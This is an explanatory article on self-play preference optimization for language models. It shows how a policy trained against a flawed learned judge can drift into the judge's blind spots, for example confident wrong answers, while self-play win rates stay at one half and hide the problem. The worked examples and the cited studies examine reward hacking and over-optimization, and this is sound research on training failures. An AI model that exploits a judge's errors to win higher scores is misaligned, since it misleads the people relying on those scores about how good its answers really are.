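# Drift toward judge errors in self-play preference optimization

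## How self-play against a learned judge works

A large language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and a chatbot's answer is sampled from those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, then adjust it by preference training. In its simplest form, preference training has the model produce two answers to a prompt and a judge pick a winner. An optimization step then changes the model's weights to make answers like the winner more probable and answers like the loser less probable. This cycle repeats over many thousands of prompts.

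The judge can be a person, but people are slow and expensive. Developers therefore usually collect human comparisons once and train a second model to predict them, or they prompt an existing language model to compare answers. Either way, the judge is software that stands in for a person's considered opinion, and "prefers" is shorthand for the number it outputs. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here, each action is a whole answer to a prompt.

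Self-play preference optimization trains a policy to produce answers that beat its own answers or those of a recent copy. The idea comes from game-playing programs, some of which became very strong at Go by playing against themselves. The rules of Go determine the winner, but self-play over text relies on a learned judge, which can be wrong. If the judge's errors are consistent, the policy and its copies can move together toward answers that the judge prefers but a careful person would not. Because they move together, the win rate between them stays near one half.

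### Why a game instead of a score

The older recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its judge, a reward model, gives each answer y a single number r(y), and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sign ≻ means "wins against". Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead gives a probability close to one. Developers fit the scores to human comparisons and then train the policy to produce high-scoring answers. Wu, Sun and colleagues point out in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) that Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, still relies on the same kind of formula.

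A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's ranking is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three people who rank three answers, A, B and C. From best to worst, the first person's ranking is C, A, B; the second's is B, C, A; and the third's is A, B, C. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score function r can reproduce these majority preferences, because r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A).

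Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a reward model trained on such data breaks the tie more or less arbitrarily, and that the damage then grows. If raters are evenly split between two answers, chance variation in fitting gives one a slightly higher score, and a policy that maximizes the score will give that answer almost every time.

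It is less clear how much this matters in practice. On a text summarization task, Munos and colleagues compared a reward model with a judge of the same size that takes both answers as input at once. At its best, the pairwise judge matched human ratings about 78% of the time, a small gain over the reward model's 76% or so.

### The preference game and its equilibrium

Both groups drop the score and work with the comparisons themselves. They set up a game in which each of two players picks a policy, π for one and π′ for the other. The payoff to the first player is

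P(π ≻ π′) = the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over prompts x, answers y from π and answers y′ from π′

and the second player receives one minus that amount. In words, the payoff is the share of comparisons that π wins, according to the judge.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. This game treats both players alike, so it has an equilibrium in which they pick the same policy, and no other policy beats that one more than half the time. In the circular example, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C with probability one third each. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's rankings, this solution is called the von Neumann winner or minimax winner. Swamy and colleagues note that when a single score explains all the preferences, the equilibrium is the policy that is best by that score. The game therefore includes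 the older recipe as a special case.

One more ingredient ties the policy to its starting point. Write μ for the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The KL divergence KL(π, μ) is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over answers y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on answers that μ would rarely give. Munos and colleagues build it into the payoff:

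P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π′, μ)

A player's distance from the reference policy μ lowers its own payoff and raises the other player's by the same amount. The number τ sets the strength of this penalty. Munos and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that the judge's estimates may be more accurate on answers like those of the reference policy, which may have produced the judge's training data.

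*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) objects that the penalty shifts the equilibrium, so that training converges on something other than the true human preference. Its method periodically updates the reference policy to reach the unpenalized game's equilibrium. The objection is sound if the judge's preferences match human preferences. Otherwise, the penalty keeps the policy away from the judge's equilibrium, which may be a bad outcome. The disagreement is therefore about how far to trust the judge, which the convergence proofs on either side cannot settle.

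### One round of self-play

Most methods in this family share a loop, which is easiest to follow in SPPO, the version by Wu and colleagues. The policy at the start of round t is π_t.

1. For each prompt, sample K answers from π_t. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, use K = 5.
2. Have the judge compare the answers in pairs. With K answers this takes on the order of K² queries.
3. Average each answer's results. The average estimates P(y ≻ π_t), the rate at which answer y beats a fresh answer from the current policy.
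4. Adjust the weights so that answers with a high average become more probable and answers with a low average less probable. The result is π_{t+1}.
5. Begin again, with π_{t+1} supplying both the new answers and the new opposition.

Step 4 approximates a rule called the multiplicative weights update:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

Here π_t(y) is the probability that the current policy gives answer y to the prompt, and π_{t+1}(y) is the probability after the update. P(y ≻ π_t) is the win rate from step 3, and the positive learning rate η sets how strongly one round counts. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication one divides the results by their sum to make the probabilities add up to one. Wu and colleagues replace that sum with a constant, which amounts to using P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 in the exponent. An answer that wins exactly half its comparisons then keeps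 its probability, while answers that win more than half become more probable and the rest become less probable.

The rule's effect compounds over rounds. If η = 1 and two answers have win rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the odds of the first against the second grow by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, in one round, and by the same factor in every later round if the gap persists. A small but steady advantage in win rate is enough to make a rare answer dominant, regardless of why the judge prefers it.

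Swamy and colleagues derived the same update for prompts and answers, and they also proved that one player is enough. Suppose two copies of a policy start from the same point and follow the same learning rule. The game is symmetric, so both face the same loss in the first round and make the same change. They then face the same loss in the second round, and so on. The copies never separate, and there is no need to store the second one. What these papers call an opponent is thus a batch of the policy's own recent answers. In most of the methods neither side receives the other's answer as input, so neither can criticize it or reply to it. Only the judge sees both. (Debate, where each side does read and attack the other's case, is a different arrangement.)

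Under the plain update, the convergence guarantees apply to the average of all the policies from round 1 to round T, which approaches the equilibrium with an error that shrinks like 1/√T. The latest policy may circle around the equilibrium without settling, much as a rock-paper-scissors player who always counters the last move keeps cycling through the three moves. Storing and averaging dozens of large models is impractical, so developers generally keep the latest one. Munos and colleagues address this with Nash-MD, an algorithm that plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. Its latest policy provably converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty.

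### What the founding papers assume about the judge

These theorems all concern the equilibrium of whatever preference function the algorithm queries, and they don't establish whether that function is right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that the analysis by Munos and colleagues assumes a known preference model. Swamy and colleagues likewise assume that the learner can query a preference function at will. They acknowledge that in practice this may be a trained or prompted model, and they list handling uncertainty in learned preference functions as future work. Their experiments used simulated robots and small discrete choices, with preferences the researchers specified themselves, and included no learned judge or language model.

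Munos and colleagues did train language models, and they were more hopeful about the judge. They suggested that optimizing preferences directly could avoid reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through behavior nobody intended. One of their arguments is that a reward model's scores depend on which policy wrote the answers it was trained on, because it scores each answer relative to those. A judge that compares two answers only has to learn the probability that a person prefers one to the other, which is the same wherever the answers came from.

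The argument holds for a perfect judge with unlimited data. But according to the same paper, an approximate judge's accuracy still depends on how much data there was on similar answers. Self-play is designed to move the policy toward new kinds of answers, so the argument is least reassuring in the later rounds, when the policy is furthest from the answers that people rated.

### Blind spots and co-adaptive drift

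P is the judge's preference function, which appears in the update. P_true is the preference function the judge is meant to reproduce, based on considered human opinion for an essay or correctness for a mathematics problem. The two agree on the winner for most pairs of ordinary answers. A blind spot is a set of answers, or of pairs of answers, on which they systematically disagree. For example, if a judge reliably prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, then confident wrong answers form a blind spot.

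Munos and colleagues found that their judge agreed with the human rating on 78% of pairs. That figure alone does not show that the judge has a blind spot, because some of the disagreements may be mistakes by the raters and others may be judge errors with no pattern. It also covers only answers that people had already rated, whereas the danger lies in answers that the policy has yet to produce.

Scattered errors are much less harmful than blind spots. Suppose random noise reverses each of the judge's verdicts with probability ε < 1/2. A win rate of P then becomes (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P), and its distance from one half becomes (1 − 2ε)(P − 1/2). Every answer's advantage shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the answers does not change. The noise slows the update, as a smaller η would, and makes each estimate less precise, but on average the update still moves in the right direction. Swamy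 and colleagues tested this kind of noise and found that their method performed about as well as a reward model in some environments and noticeably worse in others. Even a better result would have been little evidence about blind spots, because a blind spot reverses the order of some answers, and averaging over more verdicts does not correct that.

Co-adaptive drift is the joint movement of policy and opponent into a blind spot of the judge. By chance, some of the K sampled answers have a feature that the judge overrates. These answers win more often than they should, and the update makes them more probable. In the next round, more of the answers on both sides of the comparison have the feature. Those that have it still beat those that lack it, so their share keeps growing. Once nearly every answer has it, the judge is mostly comparing answers that share the feature, and the sample no longer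 contains the better answers that could have exposed the mistake to a judge able to see it. Even a small blind spot can cause drift, since one wrong verdict among three possible answers can be enough to move the equilibrium.

Drift also differs from tampering, in which a model changes the judge's weights, its instructions or the record of its verdicts. During drift, the judge works as built, and the errors come from flaws in the judge. If text in an answer happens to push a prompted judge toward a favorable verdict, this still counts as a blind spot rather than tampering, because the text doesn't change the judge.

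Over-optimization is the broader term for continuing to train after higher judge scores no longer go with higher true quality. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe it as a widely observed problem in training against a fixed reward model, so it is not limited to self-play. They doubt that the usual KL penalty is enough to prevent it and propose a method based on a different measure of distance, the χ² divergence.

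Tang and colleagues use separate symbols for the judge and the preference it stands in for, and they warn that self-play without a penalty is prone to over-optimization when the judge is inaccurate. They illustrate this with a two-player game in which each side picks a number. A coefficient in the payoff is 2 in the true game and 1 in the judge's version, so the true equilibrium is (−0.2, 0.6) and the judge's is (0, 1). Self-play without a penalty moves toward the judge's equilibrium, while a well-chosen penalty keeps the players near the true one. The example is a little too favorable to the penalty, which pulls the players back toward their starting point. That point and the judge's equilibrium are on opposite sides of the true one, so the pull was bound to help. With a worse starting point, the same pull could keep the players away from the true equilibrium.

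### What the moving opponent might contribute

When a policy trained by self-play drifts into the judge's blind spot, the judge's error is clearly part of the explanation. The role of the moving opponent is harder to determine, because it could cause the drift, speed it up or prolong it, or only conceal it, and each possibility requires different evidence.

A control run with the same policy and the same flawed judge but a fixed opponent can test whether the changing opponent causes the drift. If the judge's verdicts come from a single score, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, the answer with the highest score has the best win rate against any opponent. A policy that can give any answer and is trained without a penalty will end up giving that answer whether or not the opponent changes, so the changing opponent cannot be the cause. If the judge's verdicts form a cycle, such as preferring A to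 B, B to C, and C to A, the opponent does matter, because the best reply to one fixed set of answers may lose badly to an answer outside the set.

There is a plausible argument that self-play makes drift toward judge errors faster and longer-lasting. Against a fixed opponent, the training signal fades. Once a policy wins 98% of its comparisons with the starting model, nearly every answer it samples has a win rate close to one, so the update has little basis for favoring one answer over another. In self-play, the opponent changes each round, which keeps the comparisons close and maintains the signal. Swamy and colleagues consider this an advantage and describe it as a "perfectly shaped curriculum" that guides the learner gently. With a flawed judge, however, the signal persists after the real improvements have run out. Training then depends on smaller and smaller differences between increasingly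 similar answers, where one would expect the judge to be least reliable.

Self-play win rates can't show whether a policy is improving or drifting toward the judge's errors. The judge's two probabilities for a pair add up to one, so P(π ≻ π) = 1/2 for every policy, good or bad. Comparing a policy with its previous copy is hardly more informative. The exact multiplicative update shifts probability toward answers that beat π_t, so π_{t+1} always wins at least half its comparisons with π_t according to the judge, whether or not the answers fall in a blind spot. Healthy training and drift therefore both produce a self-play win rate at or slightly above one half. The win rate against a fixed opponent can change more during training, but if the same judge does the scoring, it can also rise through the judge's errors. Distinguishing improvement from drift requires a measure of quality that is neither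 available to the training judge nor influenced by it, such as an answer key or a panel of people.

Munos and colleagues ran an experiment close to the control run, and training against the moving opponent worked better. They trained one summarization policy by self-play and another against the fixed starting model, for 10,000 steps each. They then compared the results using PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model that had no part in the training. In these comparisons, the self-play policy beat the starting model 98% of the time. The policy trained against the starting model beat it 94% of the time, and won only 21% of its direct comparisons with the self-play policy. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which a policy overfits to the judge's reactions to one particular opponent.

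The suspicion is hard to confirm from the paper's figures. A policy that had exploited the training judge should score well with that judge. Yet the training judge, with the KL terms counted, also gave the policy trained against a fixed opponent a lower rate against the starting model (93%) than it gave the self-play policy (98%). The KL terms may account for the difference, or training against a weak fixed opponent may have taught the policy less.

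Another comparison in the same experiments points toward judge error in the self-play policy's results. The training judge preferred the self-play policy to an ordinary RLHF policy 74% of the time, while PaLM 2 preferred it 49% of the time, a tie within sampling error. Drift would produce this kind of 25-point gap between the training judge and a judge that was not used in training. But only the 74% figure includes the KL terms, and the RLHF policy trained against a different judge with a different penalty. The policy that did best against pure self-play trained against a blend of seven parts current policy to one part starting model. PaLM 2 preferred it to the self-play policy 59% of the time.

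## A worked example with one judge error

This example uses a single prompt with only two possible answers. Answer C is correct, and answer X is wrong but persuasive, like a confident proof with a gap in it. The judge prefers X to C with probability 0.7, while the true probability, that of a careful reader, is 0.05. The share of the policy's answers that are X is x, which starts at 0.01. The learning rate η is 5.

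These hypothetical numbers illustrate how the update rule behaves with a flawed judge and are not evidence about any real model. The round counts in particular don't correspond to real training. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000 and trained for three rounds. An exact update at that rate would let X take over in one round, but a real network takes only a limited number of training steps toward the update's target.

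### Ten rounds of drift

The update depends on how often each answer beats a fresh answer from the current policy. According to the judge, X ties with itself and beats C 70% of the time, so

P(X ≻ π) = 0.5x + 0.7(1 − x)

P(C ≻ π) = 0.3x + 0.5(1 − x)

The difference is 0.2x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2. X's advantage is therefore 0.2 at every value of x, and the multiplicative update multiplies the odds of X against C by e^(5 × 0.2) = e, about 2.72, in each round:

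x_t/(1 − x_t) = (1/99) · e^t

The share of X is about 0.36 after four rounds, 0.60 after five and 0.996 after ten.

If one policy's share of X is x and another's is x′, the first policy's win rate against the second is 0.5 + 0.2(x − x′) according to the judge and 0.5 − 0.45(x − x′) in truth. The table shows the results of these two formulas for each round.

| Round | Share of X | Against current copy (judge) | Against previous copy (judge) | Against starting policy (judge) | Against starting policy (truth) |
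|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.355 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.803 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.968 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
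| 9 | 0.988 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

The win rate against the previous copy barely changes. Each round adds exactly 1 to the log-odds, which can raise x by at most 0.245, so this win rate cannot exceed 0.549. It peaks in round 5 and then returns to 0.50, which looks like convergence and in a sense is. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if one answer beats every other more than half the time, the game's only equilibrium is the policy that always gives that answer. Under the judge's preferences that answer is X, although it would be C under the true preference.

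Even an outside check can miss the damage if it compares each policy only with its predecessor. Perfect readers making that comparison would give the new policy a win rate of 0.39 in round 5, which is a clear warning. In round 10 they would give it 0.497, because both policies are almost entirely X by then. Only a comparison with a much earlier policy or an answer key would still show the loss.

### Why the win rate against the current copy is always one half

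The flat column in the table does not depend on the numbers in the example. Suppose a policy gives answer i with probability π_i, and write P_ij for the probability that the judge prefers answer i to answer j. The policy's win rate against itself is the sum of π_i π_j P_ij over all pairs of answers. Swapping the labels i and j leaves the total unchanged, so one can average the two versions:

P(π ≻ π) = Σ π_i π_j P_ij = ½ Σ π_i π_j (P_ij + P_ji) = ½ Σ π_i π_j = ½

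The third step holds because P_ij and P_ji sum to one, and the last because the probabilities π_i sum to one. The proof, from *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), does not depend on whether the judge is right. It also holds for the true preference, so this number would be uninformative even with a perfect judge.

A similar identity applies to GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. When the reward is an answer's win rate within its group, the rewards in a group of a given size always add up to the same total. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that such a reward cannot change the overall objective, yet GRPO still trains on it and even amplifies it. The policy can therefore change a great deal while its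 average reward stays constant.

The proof requires P_ij + P_ji = 1, and Shi and colleagues note that several judges in use do not guarantee this, including those in the experiments of Munos and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. Suppose a judge adds 0.04 to the win probability of the answer it reads first. A policy whose answers always come first would then score 0.54 against itself. The extra 0.04 reflects only the reading order. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders returns the score to 0.5.

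### The same drift against a fixed opponent

If the opponent instead stays fixed at the starting policy, which gives C 99% of the time, X wins 69.8% of its comparisons and C wins 49.8%. The gap is again 0.2, so the share of X is the same as before in every round. Against C, X wins 70% of the time and C wins 50%. Against X, they win 50% and 30%. The gap is therefore 0.2 for any mix of the two answers the opponent gives.

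The moving opponent conceals the drift in this game, but doesn't cause it or speed it up. A developer who watches the self-play win rate sees 0.50 throughout. The win rate against the fixed opponent rises from 0.50 to 0.70, but the developer would almost certainly read the rise as progress. Some training recipes also treat a higher win rate as progress. *S-SPPO* (2026), a successor to the method of Wu and colleagues, chooses which version of the model goes on to the next round by its average win rate according to PairRM, the small preference model that also supplies the training signal. A developer in the example who compared all the versions with the starting policy in this way would pick the one from round 10, which is the worst.

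The equivalence holds only for a symmetric judge and two answers. The endpoint is more robust, because it depends only on whether the judge's probability of preferring X is above or below one half. Shi and colleagues prove that an approximate judge leads to the right equilibrium whenever one answer truly beats all the others and the judge gets the majority verdict right on every pair. A judge that preferred X with probability 0.49 would be wrong by 0.44, but training would still end at the other answer. At 0.51 the error would be only slightly larger, but training would end at X. X would take about 92 rounds to reach half of the answers, compared with five at 0.7.

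### Scores on a logistic curve

The opponent starts to matter when the policy can keep finding answers that the judge scores even higher. Suppose the judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A small gain in score then raises the win rate in proportion to the slope of the logistic curve, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), where z is the policy's score lead over the opponent. The slope is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.018 at a lead of 4.

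For this variant, let X lead C by 4 points, and add an answer Z that is just as wrong but leads C by 5. Against an opponent that always gives C, X wins 98.2% of the time and Z wins 99.3%, a gap of 0.011. Against an opponent that always gives X, X wins 50% of the time and Z wins 73.1%, a gap of 0.231. With η = 5, Z's odds against X grow by about 6% per round in the first case and more than triple in the second. The odds take about 82 rounds to grow a hundredfold against C and about 4 rounds against X.

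The difference widens as the lead grows. Suppose that new answers with slightly higher scores keep turning up and that the spread of scores within each sample is small and constant. The number of rounds needed to build a lead of L over the starting policy is then proportional to

2L + e^L − e^(−L) against the fixed starting policy, and 4L in self-play.

Training against the fixed opponent takes about 4 times as long as self-play to reach a lead of 4, and about 94 times as long to reach a lead of 8. Both eventually lead to the same result, but real training runs end after a limited number of rounds, so pressure toward X that has nearly vanished can be as good as protection against it. The argument fails if there are no higher-scoring answers to find. With only C and X, X has the same advantage over C against every opponent, even on a logistic curve.

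Pressure to win that doesn't fade is desirable when the rules decide the winner, because the result can't be misjudged. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trained programs on a card game of this kind. Opponents from the current policy gave slightly better results than a pool of older copies, apparently because games against older copies used part of the training budget on mistakes the program had already learned to beat.

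Some researchers who use a learned judge build in the fading deliberately. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) passes the reward through a function that flattens out once an answer is well above a reference level, partly to limit reward hacking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the fixed-opponent game, because its reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that the policy's answer beats a reference answer. This reward is steepest at the start of training and levels off as the policy pulls ahead.

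Fu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model in this way and compared it with one trained on the raw score. They had DeepSeek-V3, a separate language model, compare each with the starting model, and they corrected for such judges' tendency to favor long answers. The model with the saturating reward won 70.8% of the time and the model with the raw score 0.1%. The experiment did not include self-play, however, and some of the benefit may come from keeping the reward within bounds, which makes training more stable. Rescaling the reward to a bounded range, with no logistic curve, gave a win rate of 67.0%.

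Evidence from image generation points the other way. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) compares images from the same policy with each other, so the opponent changes with the policy, as in self-play. One experiment kept a single reward model and changed only how training used its scores. Maximizing the scores directly made the images drift toward a dark style, and converting them into win rates within each group of images greatly reduced the drift. This suggests that self-play can be safer than maximizing raw scores, even if it is riskier than a fixed opponent. It does not refute the fading argument, because the comparison was with raw scores, which, like self-play win rates, do not saturate.

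### Exploits that beat each other in a circle

Suppose there are three wrong answers, X₁, X₂ and X₃. The judge prefers each of them to C with probability 0.7. It also prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃ and X₃ to X₁, with the same probability each time. Shi and colleagues use a preference table of this form in their proofs. At the equilibrium, the policy gives each wrong answer one third of the time and never gives C. Each wrong answer wins half of its comparisons with this mixture, while C wins 30%.

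The one-half identity shows how quickly C disappears. The exploits' average win rate against each other is one half, however they divide their share among themselves. Their win rate against C is 0.7, so as a group they keep an advantage of 0.2 over C. Because the update is exponential, uneven win rates within the group can only add to its growth. The odds of the exploits against C therefore grow by at least a factor of e in every round, as in the two-answer game.

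The latest policy may not settle on the even mixture, though. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes earlier proofs that the multiplicative update moves toward the edge of the strategy space and fluctuates there, even when the equilibrium mixes all the strategies. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports that when the players use sampled moves, play concentrates near single strategies in games like rock-paper-scissors. One exploit would then dominate for a while until the exploit that beats it takes over, and so on.

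Training against the fixed starting policy would instead settle on a single exploit. C disappears in both cases, so the moving opponent only affects which error the policy makes.

Variety in the answers isn't reassuring either. Liu and colleagues regard an equilibrium that mixes several answers as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences. That is reasonable when the circle reflects real disagreement among people, but when the judge's errors create the circle, the policy is wrong in several ways.

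The result holds as long as C loses to the exploits on average, even if it beats one of them. Suppose the judge prefers C to X₃ with probability p > 0.5 and its other preferences stay the same. C's win rate against the even mixture is then (0.3 + 0.3 + p)/3, which exceeds one half only if p is above 0.9. If p is below 0.9, C still has no place in the equilibrium, even though the judge is right about one of the three exploits.

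### The comparison that disappears

After ten rounds of the two-answer game, x = 0.996. If the developers then discover the problem and replace the judge with one that reproduces the true preference, the new judge can correct the policy only by comparing X with C. A sample of five answers contains at least one C with probability 1 − x⁵, or about 2%. In the other 98% of samples, every comparison is between X and X and ends in a tie, which provides no training signal for the update.

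A sample of five is realistic. Wu and colleagues drew five answers per prompt, as *S-SPPO* still does, and trained on the ones the judge scored highest and lowest. If all prompts were like the example's, about 440 of the 20,000 prompts in one of their rounds would yield a sample containing C. The repaired judge would usually rank C highest in those samples, so training would at least use it.

Whether 440 useful prompts are enough depends on how well the policy generalizes. The exact update works without difficulty because it adjusts the probability of every answer, sampled or not. Under the true preference, X has a disadvantage of 0.45, so its odds shrink to about a tenth in each round, and its share falls from 0.996 to 0.21 in three rounds. If the policy could learn about each prompt only from that prompt's own samples, the first C on a given prompt would take 45 rounds on average to appear.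 A real network is somewhere in between, since what it learns on one prompt affects its answers to others.

In this situation, the moving opponent both conceals the problem and removes the signal that could correct it, because self-play has removed C from both sides of the comparison. If the opponent were the fixed starting policy, the repaired judge would compare the policy's X answers with answers that are almost all C, and X would win only about 5% of the time. In the version of the update that measures win rates against one half, this would lower the probability of X even if none of the policy's own five answers were C.

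Mixing some of the starting policy into the opponent could restore the signal, but the effect depends on how the two policies are mixed. If one in eight opposing answers came directly from the starting policy, about 13% of all opposing answers would be C. The Nash-MD algorithm of Munos and colleagues instead multiplies powers of the two policies' probabilities. With the same weights, this raises the share of C only from 0.4% to 1.5%, because the current policy's high probability for X dominates the product.

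### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

The last variant adds the KL penalty of strength τ, with the starting policy as the reference. At the equilibrium, moving a little more probability from C to X must bring no net gain. The judge's verdicts offer an advantage of 0.2 for the move. The penalty charges τ times the amount by which the log-odds of X have risen above their starting value. Setting the two equal gives

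log(x/(1 − x)) = log(0.01/0.99) + 0.2/τ

The fixed point of the Nash-MD update satisfies the same equation. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalized game has only one equilibrium, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as the quantal response equilibrium of game theory. In this equilibrium, answers with higher payoffs are more probable, but no answer has all the probability.

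At τ = 0.1 the log-odds rise by 2 and x ends at about 0.07. At τ = 0.02 they rise by 10 and x ends at about 0.996, so the penalty does almost nothing to limit the drift. Most of the change happens in a narrow range. The policy gives X about 36% of the time at τ = 0.05 and about 60% at τ = 0.04. Without an outside check, a developer could not tell which side of that range a given setting was on.

The penalty has the same effect here as stopping early. Without it, each round adds 0.2η to the log-odds, so a penalty of strength τ leaves the policy where 1/(ητ) unpenalized rounds would. That is two rounds for τ = 0.1 and ten for τ = 0.02. The penalty limits real improvements just as much. If a rare answer were better than C and the judge correctly preferred it with probability 0.7, a penalty of 0.1 would keep that answer at 7% as well.

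The formula holds only if the reference policy stays fixed. Some methods periodically reset the reference to the current policy, and the run after each reset adds another 0.2/τ to the log-odds. Five consecutive runs at τ = 0.1, with resets between them, would bring x to 0.996. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the general rule that k such runs should end where a single run with a penalty k times weaker would. Tang and colleagues similarly argue that *Magnetic Preference Optimization* essentially follows the unpenalized update because it updates its reference in this way. Letting the reference trail slowly behind the policy would only delay the accumulation, as *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) argues for image models.

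Experiments only partly support this reasoning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* found, as the rule predicts, that runs with and without resets reached about the same score from the training judge. But true quality, as measured by a separate reward, was significantly higher with resets. An argument about endpoints cannot explain this difference, because two policies can earn the same judge score with different answers. In the two-answer game, policies with the same judge score must also have the same true quality, because the share of X determines both.

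### Rare answers and partial blind spots

Every variant so far assumes that the policy sometimes gives the wrong answer. If x starts at zero, multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* states a similar condition for its update, which concentrates on the answers with the highest reward only if the starting model gives them nonzero probability.

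Language models assign at least a tiny probability to almost any text, but a very rare answer may never be sampled. If X starts at one in a million, the exact update still brings it to half of all answers in 14 rounds. But with 20,000 prompts and five answers each, the expected number of X answers in the first round is 0.1, so the judge probably won't see one. Drift could still begin with milder versions of the error. A slightly overconfident answer is much more common than a fully fabricated proof, and each step toward the error can make the next one easier to sample.

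The example also assumes that the judge errs on every prompt. Suppose it overrates X on a fraction f of prompts and matches the true preference on the rest. If X is a general habit, such as a confident tone that the policy adopts either everywhere or not at all, its average advantage is 0.2f − 0.45(1 − f), which is positive only when f is above 0.69. If the judge erred on a tenth of the prompts, training would remove the habit.

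If the policy can tell the prompts apart, it will learn X on those where the judge is wrong and C on the rest. With f = 0.1, the judge gives the final policy an overall win rate of 52% against the starting one, which looks like a modest improvement, but the true rate is 46%. On the affected prompts, the policy truly wins only about 5% of the time. Because the other 90% of prompts are included in the average, even an accurate overall win rate gives little idea of how large that loss is.

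## Hidden weaknesses in earlier self-play systems

The worked example combined a flawed judge with a changing opponent. Two older lines of research separate the two effects, because they used games whose rules decided who won. Since the scoring was correct, any weakness that stayed hidden in those systems was hidden by the choice of opponents.

### Competing populations

In a coevolution experiment, researchers keep two populations of simple programs, such as pursuers and evaders in a simulated chase. Each program competes against members of the other population. The researchers then copy the most successful programs with small changes and repeat the process for many generations.

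Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, explain why success against current rivals can't show absolute progress. In ordinary artificial evolution, every generation takes the same test, so a rising score means improvement. In coevolution, each generation is tested against rivals that are also changing. If pursuers and evaders improve at the same pace, the share of successful chases stays flat, just as it does if neither side improves. Cartlidge and Bullock call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless". Biologists named this effect after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay where she is.

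The success rates of two separate populations can diverge, whereas a policy's win rate against itself is always one half. If one population gets too far ahead, selection can no longer favor the better members of the other. Researchers call this disengagement, and it resembles the way the training signal fades against a fixed opponent.

A population selected for beating rivals can also return to earlier strategies, even though each step looks like an improvement. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) isolated this problem with three "number games" that let an observer compare a player's perceived performance with an external metric. Most real games have no such metric. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) notes that a player's objective quality can only be approximated, for example by its results against a broad range of opponents.

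### Comparison with stored ancestors

Cliff and Miller introduced a partial remedy in "Tracking the Red Queen" (1995), part of their work on pursuers and evaders controlled by small neural networks. The experimenter saves the best program of each generation. After the run, each generation's best pursuer plays the best evaders from its own generation and every earlier one, and the results form a shaded grid. If the populations have improved steadily, programs beat older opponents by wider margins, and the shading changes smoothly across the grid. If the populations are cycling regularly, the grid has diagonal bands, because programs beat recent opponents but lose to some older ones.

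Cartlidge and Bullock tested the method on rock-paper-scissors, where lasting improvement beyond an even mix of moves is impossible. Each player consisted of three whole numbers adding up to 100, which set its chances of playing rock, paper and scissors. Two populations of 20 players evolved for 256 generations. In each generation, every player faced each of its 20 opponents ten times, and high scorers were more likely to reproduce. When one population came to favor rock, the other evolved toward paper, then the first toward scissors, and so on. A full cycle took about 40 generations. The grid showed the diagonal bands once the researchers blurred out its small features.

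Real experiments seldom produce such clear patterns. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 of these grids in the literature, none with regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern. They demonstrated that this pattern could come from either irregular cycling or random drift.

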